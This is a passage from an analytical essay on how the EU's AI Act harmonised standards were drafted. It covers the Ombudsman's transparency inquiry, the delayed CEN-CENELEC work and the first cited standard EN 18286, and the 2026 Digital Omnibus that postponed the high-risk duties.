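The group relied on the rulings in *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* to argue that if a cited standard is EU law, and the public has an overriding interest in reading it, the process of writing it should be open too. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

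In January 2025, the European Commission told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they go about it. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In its reply to her in February 2026, the Commission accepted that *James Elliott* requires it to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but it still regarded the technical content as a matter for the standards organisations.

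The Commission conceded very little on transparency. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This reading of the ruling is defensible, but it means that, apart from the public consultation on a mature draft, the public gains a right to the text only after the chance to influence it has passed.

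The Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, because the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. In August 2025 it had likewise said that it did not hold or directly receive the agendas and minutes of one working group. Yet five officials from the AI Office unit have access to JTC 21's folders on that platform, and the Commission had explained that the committee uploads its minutes there. The answer therefore depends on a distinction between holding a document and being able to open it. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of that refusal, so nobody has tested the distinction.

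Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission's best argument was that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. But that doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because experts can name their employers and stay on the committee. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their members earn money by selling standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales.

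According to the fuller wording in the Commission's reply, the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation only when they use information from outside the official minutes without consent. The campaigners had quoted the ban without this condition, so their point was weaker than it first appeared. Participants may still read the ban more broadly. One person from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

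Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

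The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the organisations for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission is not legally bound to follow the suggestions, and only a court can settle whether the public has a right to the committee's minutes.

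## The missed deadlines and the 2026 change to the law

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. This would have given companies about 15 months to apply them before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The target then moved to August 2025, and during that year the two organisations acknowledged that the work would run into 2026. They published the first standard in late July 2026, just after the EU had postponed the duties it was meant to support.

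The standards were late partly because JTC 21 began drafting while the law was still under negotiation. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, 14 months after the request and only nine months before the first deadline. The European Commission then had to revise the request to match the law. In the revised version, it refers to Articles 9 to 15 of the adopted Act and notes that its 2024 work programme for standardisation had already announced the revision.

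### One standard from draft to citation

The first standard to be published covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted it as prEN 18286, and it became EN 18286 on publication. The draft went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith described it as the first harmonised standard under the Act to reach that stage.

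| Date | Stage of EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Draft submitted to the national bodies for comment and a first vote |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote on the final text closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| By 30 July 2026 | Publication |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

The last stages went faster than planned. An early catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18286*, forecast publication on 31 January 2027. A later entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the formal vote closed almost six months early. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, described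 the standard as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems.

No second citation appears to have followed by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. The rest of that suite, including the standards on the essential requirements, was still in development in July.

The citation therefore gives providers only limited help. EN 18286 applies to every sector and sets requirements for an organisation's procedures. The company that screens CVs can use it to set up its quality management, but there is still no cited standard for choosing an accuracy metric or testing for bias. A provider of facial recognition software still needs an outside assessment, because EN 18286 does not cover the essential requirements.

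The legal effect is also less certain than it would be for a standard on logging, for example. Smith wrote that the draft was intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which Article 40(1) leaves out. An authority would probably still accept the presumption, since the Commission requested, reviewed and cited the standard for this purpose, but no court has yet confirmed that reading.

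### Why the standards were late

Consensus drafting is slow even when it goes well. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from public comment to citation, after the experts had already agreed on a draft. If another standard takes as long, it must go out for comment by mid-December 2026 to be cited on the day the Annex III duties now start. Providers would then have no time to put it into practice beforehand.

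A second cause was disagreement over how much JTC 21 could take from ISO and IEC standards. Many companies wanted to stay close to those standards. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, but according to Smith, the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21 therefore needed a European text, and it had less than a year left before its first deadline.

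Writing a new standard did not always take longer than adapting an international one, though. Smith reported that prEN 18286 had overtaken ISO/IEC 24970, the draft on logging that JTC 21 was taking over from the international committees. The experts had reached consensus on the logging text, but its ballot was still a few weeks away. The lead was small and one pair of drafts is not conclusive, but the comparison suggests that coordinating two sets of committees uses up some of the time saved by adapting an international standard.

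The third cause is the hardest to remove. The Commission wants verifiable requirements, but many of the experts are unwilling to decide how much unfairness or error is tolerable. The officials criticised the drafts in a review in February 2025, only two months before the original deadline. Sending a vague clause back for revision takes months, and the second version may be no better if the experts still have no political decision to work from.

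Quality management largely avoids this problem. A standard can require a company to have a testing procedure, name the person responsible and keep records, and an auditor can check all three without knowing what error rate is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard turns legal requirements into verifiable processes, and promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. The second claim is harder to accept, because a well-documented process can still produce an unfair shortlist. Because EN 18286 largely avoids the question of acceptable error rates, its quick final stages are a poor guide to how fast the standards on bias and accuracy will move.

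A simple lack of public money seems a less likely explanation. The European Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants to develop the AI Act standards, which can pay for secretariats and outside experts. Its StandICT.eu programme has also distributed more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts across all of information technology. But that averages less than €8,000 each, which buys a few weeks of a specialist's time and would not free anyone to work on a standard for two years.

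### The attempt to speed up drafting

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for JTC 21, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups. The boards also allowed a standard to be published after a positive vote at the comment stage, without the usual second vote on the final text.

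Both measures reduce participation to some extent. A small drafting group favours people who can make time at short notice, who tend to be employees of large companies. Consumer and trade union experts can still comment when the text comes back, but by then they are asking for changes to a finished draft. Dropping the second vote affects the national standards bodies more directly. They vote at the comment stage on a text the committee will then revise, so without a second vote they cannot reject a revision that makes it worse.

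The boards had reasons to accept this shortcut. The second, formal vote comes late and normally leads to few changes of substance, and the public comment stage, where outsiders have their best chance to be heard, stays in place. EN 18286 went through the formal vote and still came out about six months ahead of the forecast, which gives little support to the view that the vote caused the delays.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

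The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus package on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The part on AI became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI systems in products regulated under Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the classification rules, the essential requirements and the obligations of providers and of the organisations that use the systems. It does not cover the Act's bans. The Omnibus added new bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these have applied since 2 December 2026.

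The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, cite late standards first. They also cite the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and the member states' delay in setting up the authorities that are to enforce the Act. Together these problems made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked a "significant increase in implementation costs". The recitals on the new dates do not quantify that increase. They do make clear that delivering the standards on time would not have solved everything, since some countries would still have had no authority to check compliance with them.

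The mention of common specifications is awkward for the Commission, which adopts them. It could argue that it had to wait while standards were expected soon. But the legislature was still postponing the law partly because a fallback designed for late standards was unavailable.

The Commission's 2025 proposal tied the new dates to the standards. The Annex III duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, and the Annex I duties after twelve months. Even without that confirmation, they would have started by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law drops the link and makes those two dates fixed. According to a recital, the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time, but the duties will apply even if it is not.

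Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, and nobody on the committee can now postpone the law by delaying a draft standard. But the situation of summer 2026 could recur in December 2027, with duties in force and few cited standards to help providers meet them. The practical difference from the proposal may be small. One standard had been cited by October 2026, and under the proposal the Annex III duties would have started earlier than they now will only if the Commission had confirmed before June 2027 that the rest were ready.

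Manufacturers of regulated products are waiting for the Commission as well as for the standards. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due by 1 August 2027. The Omnibus also largely moved machinery out of the Act and into the Machinery Regulation, which is to receive matching AI requirements by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act, so JTC 21's work will have legal effect beyond the Act.

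### Who gains and who loses from the delay

Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards* (2025) and concluded that late standards would leave companies too little time to comply by August 2026. They recommended later deadlines. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests and certifies AI systems, and has served on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to comply. The study reflects the view of the regulated industry, though this does not make its finding wrong. Its interviewees were also forecasting the time and cost of meeting standards that did not yet exist.

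Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in 2025 for 24 more months. The 2026 change to the law gave companies 16 for Annex III systems and 12 for regulated products. The industry's best argument is that without a delay, companies would have to do the work twice, first based on their own reading of the Act and again once the standard appeared. This would be harder for small firms than for large ones. The argument is strongest for biometric systems, because the arrangements for outside assessment were also delayed.

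One argument against postponement is that standards were always voluntary and companies have known the essential requirements since 2024. A provider can test its CV-screening software for bias without waiting for a committee to describe the method. Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and leaves job and loan applicants without the Act's protections for longer.

The transitional rule in Article 111 makes the delay more serious than a 16-month wait. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling identical ones under the exemption. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems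 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. In the private sector, the exemption's effect depends on how often companies redesign their software and what authorities count as a significant change.

A short, fixed extension was probably justified for biometric systems, because the missing standards changed what the law required of providers. The case for an extension was weaker for software that companies assess themselves, and the legislature could have limited the damage by keeping the old cut-off date for the exemption.

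Lorenz had expected in 2021 that the standards might take years, which he thought would give diplomats time to learn the system. More than five years passed between the creation of JTC 21 and the first citation, but that time was useful only while a text was still open. For quality management, that period ended in June 2026, and for the delayed drafts, the decisive work moved to a small group of experts who were already taking part. A foreign ministry that spent those years learning how standardisation works, without sending anyone to the working groups, would have been too late to influence the first standard.
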